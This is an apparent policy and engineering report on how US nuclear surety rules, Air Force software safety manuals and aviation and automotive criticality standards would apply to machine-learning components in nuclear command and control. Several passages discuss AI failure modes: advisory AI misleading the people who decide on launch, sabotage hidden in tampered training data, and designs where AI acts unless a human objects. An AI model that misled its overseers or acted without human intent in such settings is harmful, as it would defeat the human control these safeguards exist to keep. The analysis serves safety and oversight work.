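# Keeping Machine Learning Out of Safety-Critical Nuclear Weapon Functions

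## Nuclear surety, the launch chain and machine learning

Nuclear surety is the set of safety, security and control measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon while leaving it usable when a legitimate order comes. Weapon engineers apply these measures most strictly to the surety-critical functions, which US Air Force manuals call "nuclear critical functions": authorizing the use of a weapon, prearming and arming it, and launching it or releasing it from an aircraft. Strict rules also cover everything that can affect these functions.

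The US military wants to use artificial intelligence in the network that warns of attack and carries the president's orders, mostly to advise people rather than to operate anything. Keeping this software away from surety-critical functions depends partly on how systems are connected and partly on what people do with its advice. Most of the published rules on the subject are American.

### Always and never

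*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official handbook on nuclear weapons, reduces its subject to the requirement that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never at any other time or for any other reason. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) applies the same "always/never" requirement to NC3, the people, sensors, computers and links through which a government warns, directs and orders its nuclear forces. NC3 must always deliver an order from the president, whatever the conditions, and must never allow a launch without one.

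A nuclear weapon must never detonate by accident but must nearly always work when used. Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard. In a modern American warhead, designers enclose the parts that set off the detonation in a barrier against stray electricity. The gateway through the barrier is a stronglink, a switch that opens only when it receives one particular pattern of electrical pulses. Nearby is a weaklink, a component that the weapon needs in order to fire and that designers make fragile so that a fire or a crash destroys it before the stronglink gives way. Each of these parts lowers the chance of an accident but is also one more thing that has to work in wartime. The handbook acknowledges this trade-off and notes that some warheads lack certain safety features, including a less sensitive explosive that is heavier and takes up more room.

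Under the "never" requirement, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in ordinary conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million per event. Reliability engineers focus on what must work, while safety engineers focus on how things fail and prefer passive protection that holds whether or not anybody acts. The Defense Department formalizes these requirements in four surety standards.

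The same conflict arises in the command network. Spare command posts make an order more likely to survive an attack on Washington. One of them, the Navy's E-6B aircraft, can launch land-based Minuteman III missiles if the underground launch centres are lost. But every extra post is another place from which a false order could come, so it needs guarding. Speed and safety conflict too, because each check that stops a mistaken launch takes minutes that may not be available when an order is genuine.

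### From sensor to weapon

An adversary's long-range missile would reach the United States in about half an hour or less. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track it in mid-flight.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the work of detecting and interpreting a possible attack into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors report an event, and analysts combine the reports with intelligence about anything else that looks hostile. Operators check automated displays and confirm with the sensor sites that the data are valid. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, then judges whether an attack on North America is under way. The assessment carries most weight when two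 kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, report the same event, which specialists call dual phenomenology. Even then, the assessment always includes the commander's own judgment of the data.

The assessment goes to the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on an emergency conference call. Advisers explain what a nuclear strike would likely achieve and its legal and diplomatic consequences, but they have no vote. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the president's sole authority over nuclear use to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), military advisers may counsel the president but must then transmit and carry out the order.

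Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters that runs US nuclear forces, prepares strike options before that call, as the former Pentagon official John Harvey describes, and can replan rapidly if none of them fits. For each option, staff have already chosen targets, estimated how well each would withstand a blast, and matched weapons to them. In choosing an option, the president therefore also relies on the staff's earlier choices and calculations.

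Once the president has made a decision and proved his or her identity with a code, a command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message and sends it to missile silos, submarines and bombers. Aircraft can relay the message if ground links fail. Crews compare the codes in the message with sealed codes they keep. They carry out the launch steps only if the codes match, working at least in pairs so that each person can catch the other's errors.

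The last checks happen inside the weapon, where modern safety rules call for two independent stronglinks. The first needs a pattern that the weapon does not store, so a human has to enter it. The second opens when the weapon's own sensors detect the expected flight, which for a ballistic missile means leaving the atmosphere and re-entering it.

US doctrine does not describe nuclear command and control as a chain. It names five functions, which map onto the chain as follows.

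| Function | What it covers | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Detection and assessment |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use | Before the crisis, and again if the prepared options do not fit |
| Decision-making | Review and consultation when leaders consider nuclear use | The conference and the president's choice |
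| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorized use | The order, the crew's action and the weapon |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Every day, underneath all the rest |

Authorizing, arming and launching belong to force direction, so the strictest engineering is at the end of the chain. The boundaries between functions are less clear in practice than in a table. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions to blur together in a crisis, and the network has more than 250 components, built up over decades without a single design. A president may have only half an hour to make a decision, but in some crises would have days or weeks.

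### Why learned software is hard to prove safe

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives an example from missile warning, software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks. It uses data such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.

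A programmer could attempt the same job with explicit rules, such as a rule that anything below a certain speed at a certain height is not a missile. A reviewer could then check each rule against a written requirement, and testers could test each branch of the program. To build a learned version, engineers instead collect many example tracks labeled with the correct answers. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels.

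The trained network may well outperform the hand-written rules, but it gives a safety reviewer much less to work with. There is no full written specification to check the program against, because nobody wrote down what distinguishes a missile; there are only the examples. Reading the code helps little, since the behaviour depends on the trained numbers, and no single one corresponds to a rule that a person could approve or delete. Researchers have ways of probing such networks, but none is equivalent to a line-by-line review. The network can also give a wrong answer with high confidence when a track is unlike anything in the training set, such as one from a new kind of gliding missile that manoeuvres in flight.

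Testing can make up for some of this, but the number of trials required limits how much. If a component fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. For one in a billion, they need about three billion. Those limits apply to warheads, not warning software, but they indicate the failure rates surety engineers have in mind. Engineers can reach such figures for a stronglink without billions of trials because it is a simple device with one job, so they can analyse it and compare its pulse pattern with the signals that lightning or static might produce.

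The trials would also have to resemble a real nuclear missile attack, which no country has ever suffered, so examples have to come from test launches and simulations. The retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that no present model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Shanahan also worries that when several learned components work together, a small error in one could spread through the others and produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

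In a September 2025 article, Shanahan judged large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The models have become far more capable since then, but that answers only part of the objection. A model that makes fewer errors on average is useful, but surety rules limit rare failures, and a lower average error rate does not show what those failures will look like.

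### Where the US military wants AI

Public statements by US officers and officials touch all five functions, mostly as plans.

In situation monitoring, existing warning systems are semi-automated, and human operators still interpret the output. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported in September that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. Agahi describes the aim as combining satellite, radar and other intelligence and finding connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also sees a use for AI in spotting faulty sensors, which have caused nuclear false alarms before. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, argues from government documents and contracting records that AI is also entering systems meant to predict launches. If so, that use deserves more suspicion than the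 others, because a predicted launch cannot be confirmed by a second sensor as a missile in flight can.

General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command until 2025, spoke most often about planning and decision-making. In late 2024 he said he wanted to answer a president's request for options in a few minutes, rather than the couple of hours it might then have taken. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making, with humans keeping authority and accountability.

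One surprising proposal is to use AI in force direction. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans at the Air Force command that runs bombers and land-based missiles, suggested on a panel that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the national leadership to the forces. The software would not write the order. If the codes in the message are sound, a bad route could delay or lose an order but could not forge one, so the danger is to the "always" half of the demand. Neuman wanted a human in the loop because corrupted data would make the output untrustworthy. Yet he argued for the software on the grounds that a human operator cannot tell which routes an enemy has compromised, and such an operator would therefore be poorly placed to check the software's choice.

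Force management is the least contentious area. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same panel that AI could study past data to predict when communications systems will need maintenance. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging missiles* described a plan for a single AI interface to the Minuteman III's maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems.

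Uses already in the field are harder to find. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. They make an exception for NC3 cybersecurity, where work has continued. The military used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 operations in Iran, but those operations were conventional. Salem reports in *STRATCOM*, an account of the command's annual symposium, that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has since listed AI integration among the Pentagon's modernization efforts.

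None of these officers identified a learned component already in use in nuclear warning, in the president's decision or in the delivery of orders. In 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Neuman's statement months earlier that AI must be part of the next generation of NC3. Shanahan's claim is most plausible if "directly" means giving AI a part in authorizing or executing a launch, which every American officer on record rules out. Most of what they do want is advisory AI, meaning a learned component whose output goes to a person and does not itself trigger any action. Shanahan thinks advisory AI is almost certain to spread through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, and warns that leaders may not know when it has shaped what they are reading.

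Other nuclear-armed states publish far less about how their command systems work, and their use of AI in them is largely unknown. When the United Nations gathered national views on autonomous weapons in 2024, China wrote in general terms about a duty to manage the risks of AI, and Russia offered a definition of such weapons and some legal limits. Neither statement is about nuclear command. China has also agreed with the United States that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not settle what software may inform those humans. It is hard to infer much from these states' conventional forces, because in some of these countries, Shanahan notes, the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred than in the United States.

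## What makes a function surety-critical

Under US rules, a function is surety-critical if it readies a nuclear weapon for use. Software is critical if it can wrongly trigger such a function or stop a weapon from returning to a safe state. Both tests depend on where a component sits relative to the signals that ready a weapon, and neither mentions AI, so the strictest rules could apply to a trained network in one position but not to the same network in another.

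The Defense Department sets general standards, and each military service writes design rules to meet them. The Air Force publishes its rules for bombers and land-based missiles in enough detail to apply them to particular cases. The Air Force rules do not cover the Navy's submarine-launched missiles.

### The four standards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as DoD Instruction 3150.02, took effect on December 17, 2024. It calls for "positive measures", meaning safeguards, procedures and design features adopted for the purpose, to prevent:

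1. a nuclear yield from a weapon that is in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon without an emergency war order or direction from competent authority;
3. inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones such as a crash;
4. unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized prearming, arming, launch or release.

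The instruction defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will never happen.

The important change is in the fourth standard. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), this standard required only adequate security under a separate policy on protecting weapons. The department's press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, explained the change. In it, Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, noted that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. Cold War weapons are now being replaced by systems that rely much more on digital technology. The new instruction defines "digital means" broadly, as any way of gaining logical access to a system's technology, including software and anything else that stores, processes or communicates data.

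This wording would cover an advisory AI tool that gave an intruder a route into a launch system, even if the tool had no part in launching. It is much less clear that the wording covers bad advice. If a president gives a genuine order because of a false warning, the order is authorized and the crews who carry it out are doing their job, so nobody has breached any of the four standards.

The new wording may not be in force yet, because changes to the standards take effect only after the Pentagon publishes new implementing rules and the services revise theirs. In July 2026, *DoD Issuances*, the Department of Defense's official list of its rules, still showed the 2014 manual. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive issued in January, implements both the new instruction and the old manual. The Air Force's public design manuals still contain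 the old fourth standard.

The standards apply to a "nuclear weapon system", which means the weapon, its means of delivery, and the associated equipment, facilities, procedures and people. They also apply to allied systems that carry US weapons. The definition does not include warning satellites or the president's emergency conference. Nuclear command and control has its own classified directive.

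The Energy Department, which is responsible for warhead design, has parallel standards. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, requires anyone working on a nuclear explosive to have at least two independent measures to interrupt every credible path to an unintended detonation. The order also says staff should remove a hazard if they can, use engineered features if they cannot, and turn to administrative measures only where engineering is not enough. An instruction to double-check an AI's output is an administrative measure, the weakest kind of protection in that ranking.

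### The critical functions

The Department of the Air Force (2023) sets out the critical functions in manual 91-118, its design rules for nuclear weapon systems.

| Function | What happens | A main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Secure information from the command network unlocks the weapon system for use | Without it, a crew cannot launch a ground-based missile or prearm a weapon on an aircraft |
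| Prearming | A reversible first step prepares the weapon so that later steps can lead to detonation | The step needs a unique signal that the system does not hold in memory beforehand |
| Launching | A rocket motor ignites | One command arms the ignition system and a separate one ignites the motor |
| Releasing | A bomb or missile separates from its aircraft | One command unlocks the release system and a separate one releases the weapon |
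| Arming | The weapon becomes ready for its fuze to fire it | The weapon must first detect that it has left the aircraft or launch site |
| Navigation validation | A guided weapon checks that its course leads to an authorized target | The weapon does not detonate if the check fails |

For most of these functions, the manual sets a maximum probability of failure. The probability of an accidental programmed launch of a ground-based missile must be below one in a trillion over the missile's lifetime in normal conditions. The limit for accidentally dropping a weapon from an unlocked release system is one in a thousand each time a crew unlocks the system.

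Testing complete systems could never confirm the one-in-a-trillion figure, but engineers can reach very low failure probabilities by combining barriers. If two barriers fail independently, each once in a million times, they fail together once in a trillion. That calculation is wrong if a single component can affect both barriers, which is a good reason to keep a program that nobody can fully analyse away from either.

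The manual also requires that no single component failure, and no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts, can activate a critical function. Only the authorization and launch controls may start a missile launch. Before an emergency action message arrives, the weapon system must not contain enough information to generate that message. A faulty or hostile program with complete control of a launch centre's computers should therefore lack some of the information needed to generate it.

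### Tracing a critical signal

An order to arm a weapon may pass through dozens of components, so a list of functions is not enough to identify which pieces of software matter. Engineers identify them using the Department of the Air Force's manual 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). Its central idea is the critical signal, an action or message that deliberately helps to activate a critical function or return the weapon to a safe state.

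The office in charge of a weapon system first traces each critical signal from the human act that starts it to its effect on the weapon. The office lists every component along the way, how each could affect the signal, and what protects the signal from that component.

Engineers then ask whether the component is designed to interpret the signal. A processor that can recognize a message as a prearm command meets this test. They also ask whether the component could alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a function or keeps the weapon from returning to a safe state. A component does not meet this second test if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact, valid and from the right source. A component that meets either test has an "impact" on the signal, and the Air Force classifies its software as nuclear critical. An independent organization must then examine that software for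 mistakes and deliberate sabotage.

The same examination must then extend to any program in the software's memory partition and anything on the same programmable chip. A memory partition is a division inside a computer that stops one program from altering another's memory. A program that only keeps a maintenance log might have nothing to do with arming commands, but a bug in it could overwrite the memory that holds one. If designers move the logging program to a different processor or a properly separated partition, that reason for examining it disappears.

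An AI tool could thus face the strictest review merely because somebody installed it in the wrong place. But a very capable system with great influence over people could avoid that review if it has no access to the signal path.

Software that only provides information is not automatically exempt, however. The manual covers programs that monitor the use of a weapon as well as those that act on it. Designers of nuclear-capable aircraft must provide a warning of abnormal weapon conditions that stays on until a crew member acknowledges it. A less demanding independent review applies to software that carries targeting data within a bomber or missile, supplies navigation data or tests weapon parts, although aircraft mission planning software is exempt. Advisory AI usually falls outside the manual because it advises on something other than the state of the weapon, such as whether an attack is under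 way.

### Human intent and the two affirmations

The manual defines human intent as an action by an authorized person to engage a critical function, such as operating a switch or entering a code. Every critical signal that readies a weapon must start with such an action. Software may automatically send the final, irreversible launch or release signal, but only after two distinct human affirmations, neither of which an operator could make by accident. Prearming followed by authorization meets this requirement, as does prearming followed by a launch or release command.

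The two affirmations need not come from two people. The Air Force's design rules allow for aircraft that one person can operate in combat. For ground-launched missiles, though, manual 91-118 also requires that no single operator be able to transmit the authorization or launch command.

Cancelling is deliberately easier than proceeding. One human action must be enough to withdraw intent at any point before launch or release, and the software must then undo the critical signals it has sent. An automated system that detects a serious failure may start a safing command, the message that makes a weapon safe, without human action, because human intent is implied under the manual.

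The Department of the Air Force also tells designers to avoid systems in which someone has to act to stop a critical signal. Its example is a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator flips a switch. An AI system that proposed a critical step and carried it out unless a human objected would have the same flaw, even if the human had plenty of time and good information.

These rules protect well against a machine that acts without people, but only weakly against one that misleads them. An operator who presses the correct switches because of a false display has still supplied human intent. The analysis starts with the operator's action and does not cover the software that led to it. This gap may be small for a missile crew, which acts on a coded order rather than on its own judgment of events, but it is larger for the people who decide whether to give the order.

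### A neural network under the software rules

The Air Force has been rewriting manual 91-119. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day conference where more than 80 specialists worked on a version meant to give weapon programmes more flexibility. The Air Force Safety Center's photo caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), dates the work to June 2025, with publication planned for later that year. In July 2026, the Air Force's publications website still offered the March 2020 text with amendments from August 2022. This text does not mention machine learning, so applying it to a neural network takes some interpretation.

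Suppose an engineer wants to put a small neural network in the path of a critical signal. The network is frozen, which means training is over and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, no longer change. A short program, perhaps written in C, multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results. The weights are in a separate data file.

The manual counts data files as software if they affect what the weapon system does, so reviewers cannot approve the short program without also reviewing the weights, even if the engineer separates the two.

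| Rule | Frozen network | Network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| A program may not modify its own instructions | Passes | Passes on a literal reading, but its weights count as software and they change |
| Execution must be deterministic | Can pass, with care | Doubtful, since the same input may give a different output after an update |
| Constants must be in read-only memory | Passes | Does not apply, because the weights are no longer constants |
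| Source code must be intelligible and easy to audit | The short program passes, but the weights do not | The same problem, with weights that also change |
| Safety requirements must trace down to the smallest unit of software | Fails | Fails |
| Only a certified version may enter service | Can pass, if it wins certification | Fails after the first update |

A frozen network can be deterministic. It does the same arithmetic each time, so it can give the same output for the same input. Engineers would have to turn off any random choices, such as those a chatbot uses to vary its wording. They would also have to fix the order of the calculations, because computers round numbers at each step and a different order can change the result slightly. The manual expressly bans random algorithms only in software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands, but its general coding standards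 also require determinism. A deterministic network can still be unreliable, because it may give the same wrong answer every time to an input that nobody thought to test.

The audit rule is harder to interpret, but exempting the network's weights would defeat its purpose. Reviewers are supposed to reach a conclusive judgment, and they cannot do so from the page of readable C that runs the network, which would look identical whether the network was good at its job or useless. An exemption could fit the letter of the rule, which applies to source code, because the weights are a long table of constants and any program may contain one. However, the manual applies the rule even to code that a tool generates automatically.

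Neural networks fail most clearly on traceability. Developers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the smallest unit of software, usually a single function or procedure, but no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement such as the one that bars a prearm command without consent.

Reviewers would learn very little from some of the manual's checks, even if a neural network passed them. To find unused code, for example, the Air Force prefers a test that records which statements run. In a simple network nearly every line runs on every input, so one trial could produce an almost perfect score. To find sabotage, reviewers look for code that does something it should not, but a saboteur who had tampered with the training examples might leave no suspicious line to find. Reviewers also rebuild the program from its source and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer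 delivered. A match would show that nobody had swapped the weights since the review, but not that the training had been sound.

Large commercial models would fail for simpler reasons. Software that can affect a critical signal may not run on a general-purpose computer. The manual recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new programs, bans programs from requesting extra memory after start-up, and allows commercial software only if its source code is available for full review. A weapon programme that cannot meet a rule may ask for a deviation, but it is difficult to see what argument would justify one for a large language model.

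If a network continued to learn in service, each change to its weights would also produce a version that nobody had certified, and developers must put every change through the same tests as the original. The Air Force allows frequent updates to software that is not nuclear-critical, on strict conditions. Nuclear-critical software may send status information to the frequently updated software but may not process anything it sends back. Designers must also encrypt any critical signals that leave the protected area, and the outside software must have no means of decrypting them. The same arrangement would suit an AI tool that reads weapon data and advises people about it.

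### Four hard cases

The simplest borderline case is a component that relays an encrypted order. The Department of the Air Force gives the example of a device that converts a prearm signal from one digital format to another. The device cannot interpret the signal, and encryption keeps it from changing the signal meaningfully, so it is not nuclear critical. If developers built its software specifically for the weapon system, it still needs the less demanding independent review.

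But a relay can also lose messages. If it loses an order to prearm, the weapon stays safe, and the manual classes this as a reliability failure. Losing a safing command is a safety failure, because the weapon may stay ready after an operator has tried to cancel. Encryption does not help, because a receiver cannot check a message that never arrives. The manual describes a simple remedy for a related problem, the failure of a main processor. A small separate device deactivates every critical function if it stops receiving regular "keep alive" messages. Cancellations could also be lost under General Neuman's proposal to let AI choose routes for messages to the forces, although those messages travel mostly through the command network rather than the weapon system.

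A typical maintenance predictor is harmless because it only recommends which parts technicians should look at and is not on the path of a critical signal. That changes if its output replaces a test. Software needs an independent review if it confirms that a critical part works before technicians install it, or if it could wrongly pass a damaged part that the weapon relies on to become safe. Following the predictor with a certified test is a good way to keep it out of the critical function. Manual 91-118 takes this approach with test equipment at repair depots, which needs no separate certification if units recheck the critical circuits before using the parts with nuclear weapons. The protection would disappear if technicians began to skip the later test for parts that the AI had rated as healthy.

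The definition of nuclear-critical software includes any software that could prevent a safing command, even if it can never arm or launch a weapon. A learned fault detector that blocks messages it classifies as spurious, including safing commands, is therefore nuclear critical, even though designers might add it for safety. It would also conflict with a rule that gives safing commands priority over all other messages.

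The detector would still belong to the category if the arrangement were reversed, so that it could send safing commands but not block them. A safing command is itself a critical signal, and software that initiates one is nuclear critical. A false alarm would now make the weapon unusable when a president had ordered its use, so the risk is now to the "always" side of the always/never requirement. The detector could stay out of the category only as an extra source of advice, with simpler certified software doing the required fault detection and people deciding how to respond to the detector's warnings.

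The last and hardest case is a learned program that would help an officer confirm that an order really comes from the president by estimating whether the voice on the line is a deepfake, a synthetic imitation. The program would send nothing to a weapon, but the strictest review applies to any component that validates a critical signal, and the program's purpose is close to validation.

On a literal reading, a fake-voice detector would probably not count as surety-critical, because the officer makes the decision and the detector has no electronic connection to the signal. In practice, its status should depend on what else the officer requires. If the president must always supply a correct identification code, and the detector can only add a reason for doubt, then a fake voice that fools the detector still cannot produce a valid order. But the detector could delay a genuine order by wrongly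 flagging the president's voice. If officers came to accept a favourable voice result in place of a code that failed or arrived garbled, the detector would be validating orders, whatever its official description.

An outsider cannot tell from the public manuals whether a voice-deepfake detector would count as critical. The manuals require authorization to reach the weapon securely through command channels, but they do not describe how people higher up establish who gave the order. The rules for that stage are largely classified, including the Pentagon's directive on the safety and security of nuclear command and control and its standards for protecting the communications. Even the five command functions in a public Air Force instruction come from a Joint Chiefs document marked secret. There is a strong case that the detector should count as critical, because no later safeguard, from the crew's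 code check to the switches inside the warhead, would detect that an order had been wrongly accepted.

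## Criticality levels in aircraft and cars

The US Air Force decides how strictly to review software mainly by where it sits relative to a critical signal. Engineers of airliners and cars instead ask what would happen to people if a function failed. They give the function a criticality level based on that harm, and the level sets how rigorously they must build and check it. This approach can cover a system that only advises a pilot, which the Air Force's test mostly leaves out. But it depends on someone rating the harm correctly, and the rating was badly wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

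### From severity to a development level

Aircraft designers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function could go wrong and rate the effect of each failure. Wheel brakes, for example, might fail on landing or lock during take-off. ARP4754B, a guideline from the standards body SAE International, describes how to turn these ratings into development assurance levels, from A for the most dangerous failures to E for harmless ones. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, then sets the objectives developers must meet at each level, as the engineering software company Ansys explains. An objective might be to show that every requirement has a test.

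The severity classes and failure rates below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
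| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The rate limits are order-of-magnitude figures. For a catastrophic failure, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, and it uses the numbers to supplement engineering judgment. A separate, stricter rule prohibits designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight.

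Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but level A is stricter. Someone other than the author must carry out more of the checks, and the tests must be more thorough. Level C tests must run every statement in the program. Level B tests must also cover both outcomes of every decision. Level A tests must do both and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

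None of this work measures how often the software will fail. Engineers can estimate how quickly wires and valves wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it. Levels in DO-178C therefore reflect how much care developers took to find mistakes, with Level A requiring the most, rather than a failure rate. The one-in-a-billion calculation covers the hardware around the program.

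Care is harder to substitute for measurement when the software is a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that the coverage tests that separate levels A, B and C no longer distinguish good testing from poor testing for such networks. The Air Force's check for unused code fails for the same reason.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

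Carmakers use a different scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from the standard ISO 26262. Its letters run the other way, from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The grade below A is "QM", for quality management, which means that the standard adds no safety requirements beyond ordinary good engineering.

Three ratings determine the grade:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are probably fatal or that people may not survive.
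- Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. It runs from E1, very rarely, to E4, more than about a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 per cent could.

The standard combines the three ratings in a table, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. Each rating can also be zero, for example when no injuries are expected, and then no grade is needed.

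Suppose the steering locks at motorway speed. The crash could kill (S3), cars spend much of their time at speed (E4), and hardly any driver could recover (C3). The total is 10, so the steering needs ASIL D. If engineers could show that 99 per cent of drivers would recover, the total would fall to 8 and the same steering would need only ASIL B, which is two grades lower and requires less rigorous engineering.

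Aircraft ratings contain a similar assumption, though less explicitly, because the severity of a failure depends partly on whether the crew can handle it. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, no standard converts between the aircraft and car scales, and a part approved under one needs separate evidence under the other.

### Splitting a top-grade requirement

Meeting an ASIL D requirement is expensive, and nobody knows how to build a large neural network to that grade by conventional means. ISO 26262 offers a way around this called decomposition, in which two independent channels share one requirement. Designers may split ASIL D into two B channels, a C and an A, or a D and a QM. The last option allows an ungraded learned component to work beside a checker built to ASIL D.

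For example, a hazard analysis might assign ASIL D to the requirement that a car must never brake hard when the road ahead is clear. The car's neural network requests braking when it detects an obstacle in camera images. A short conventional program uses radar to calculate the distance and closing speed of anything ahead, and blocks hard braking unless those figures justify it. The network is rated QM(D) and the conventional program D(D), where the letter in brackets is the original grade.

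Each channel in this split must satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the checker alone must be able to stop needless braking, even if the network constantly commands it. The switch that combines the two channels and the tests of the combined system must also meet ASIL D. Decomposition does not relax the limit on random hardware failures, which for ASIL D is typically one in 100 million per hour.

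Engineers must then show that the channels are independent. A failure in one must not spread to the other, for instance by overwriting its memory, and no single cause may disable both. The usual causes of a joint failure are a shared power supply, processor or clock, but two teams working from the same mistaken specification can also produce matching errors.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the network asks for needless hard braking once in 1,000 hours, and the checker wrongly approves one such request in 100,000. If the errors are independent, the car brakes needlessly about once in 100 million hours. Now suppose the checker uses the network's camera to save money, and once in 100,000 hours both mistake glare on a wet road for an obstacle. The car then brakes needlessly about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often, even though neither program has become worse.

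If the sensor is shared, the designers can no longer claim the split for failures that start there. They can give the checker a different kind of sensor, or develop the shared one to ASIL D. The second choice would prevent many electronic faults but might not help with glare, because a camera that is working correctly can still record a misleading picture. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a malfunction.

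The checker also protects only against false alarms. It cannot help when the network misses a pedestrian, and it may mistakenly block braking that the network correctly requested. In nuclear terms, this arrangement helps meet the "never" requirement but makes the "always" requirement slightly harder to meet.

Aviation is stricter about such splits. When a combination of errors could be catastrophic, ARP4754B requires either one of the independent parts to be developed to level A or two of them to level B, and none of the others may fall below level C. A channel with no assigned level would therefore be unacceptable, even if it were paired with a perfect checker.

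### The hazard rating of MCAS

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that used no machine learning. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals.

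Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 review, Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognize the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if necessary, follow a memorized procedure to switch off the stabilizer's motor. Boeing expected them to start reacting within about four seconds. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a fault would set off.

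The US House transportation committee's 2020 report found evidence against the assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

The rule against catastrophic single failures does not apply at a "major" rating. The aircraft had two vanes that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used one at a time and did not compare them. Boeing could not have defended that design under a catastrophic rating, because a single bad vane was enough to trigger the hazard.

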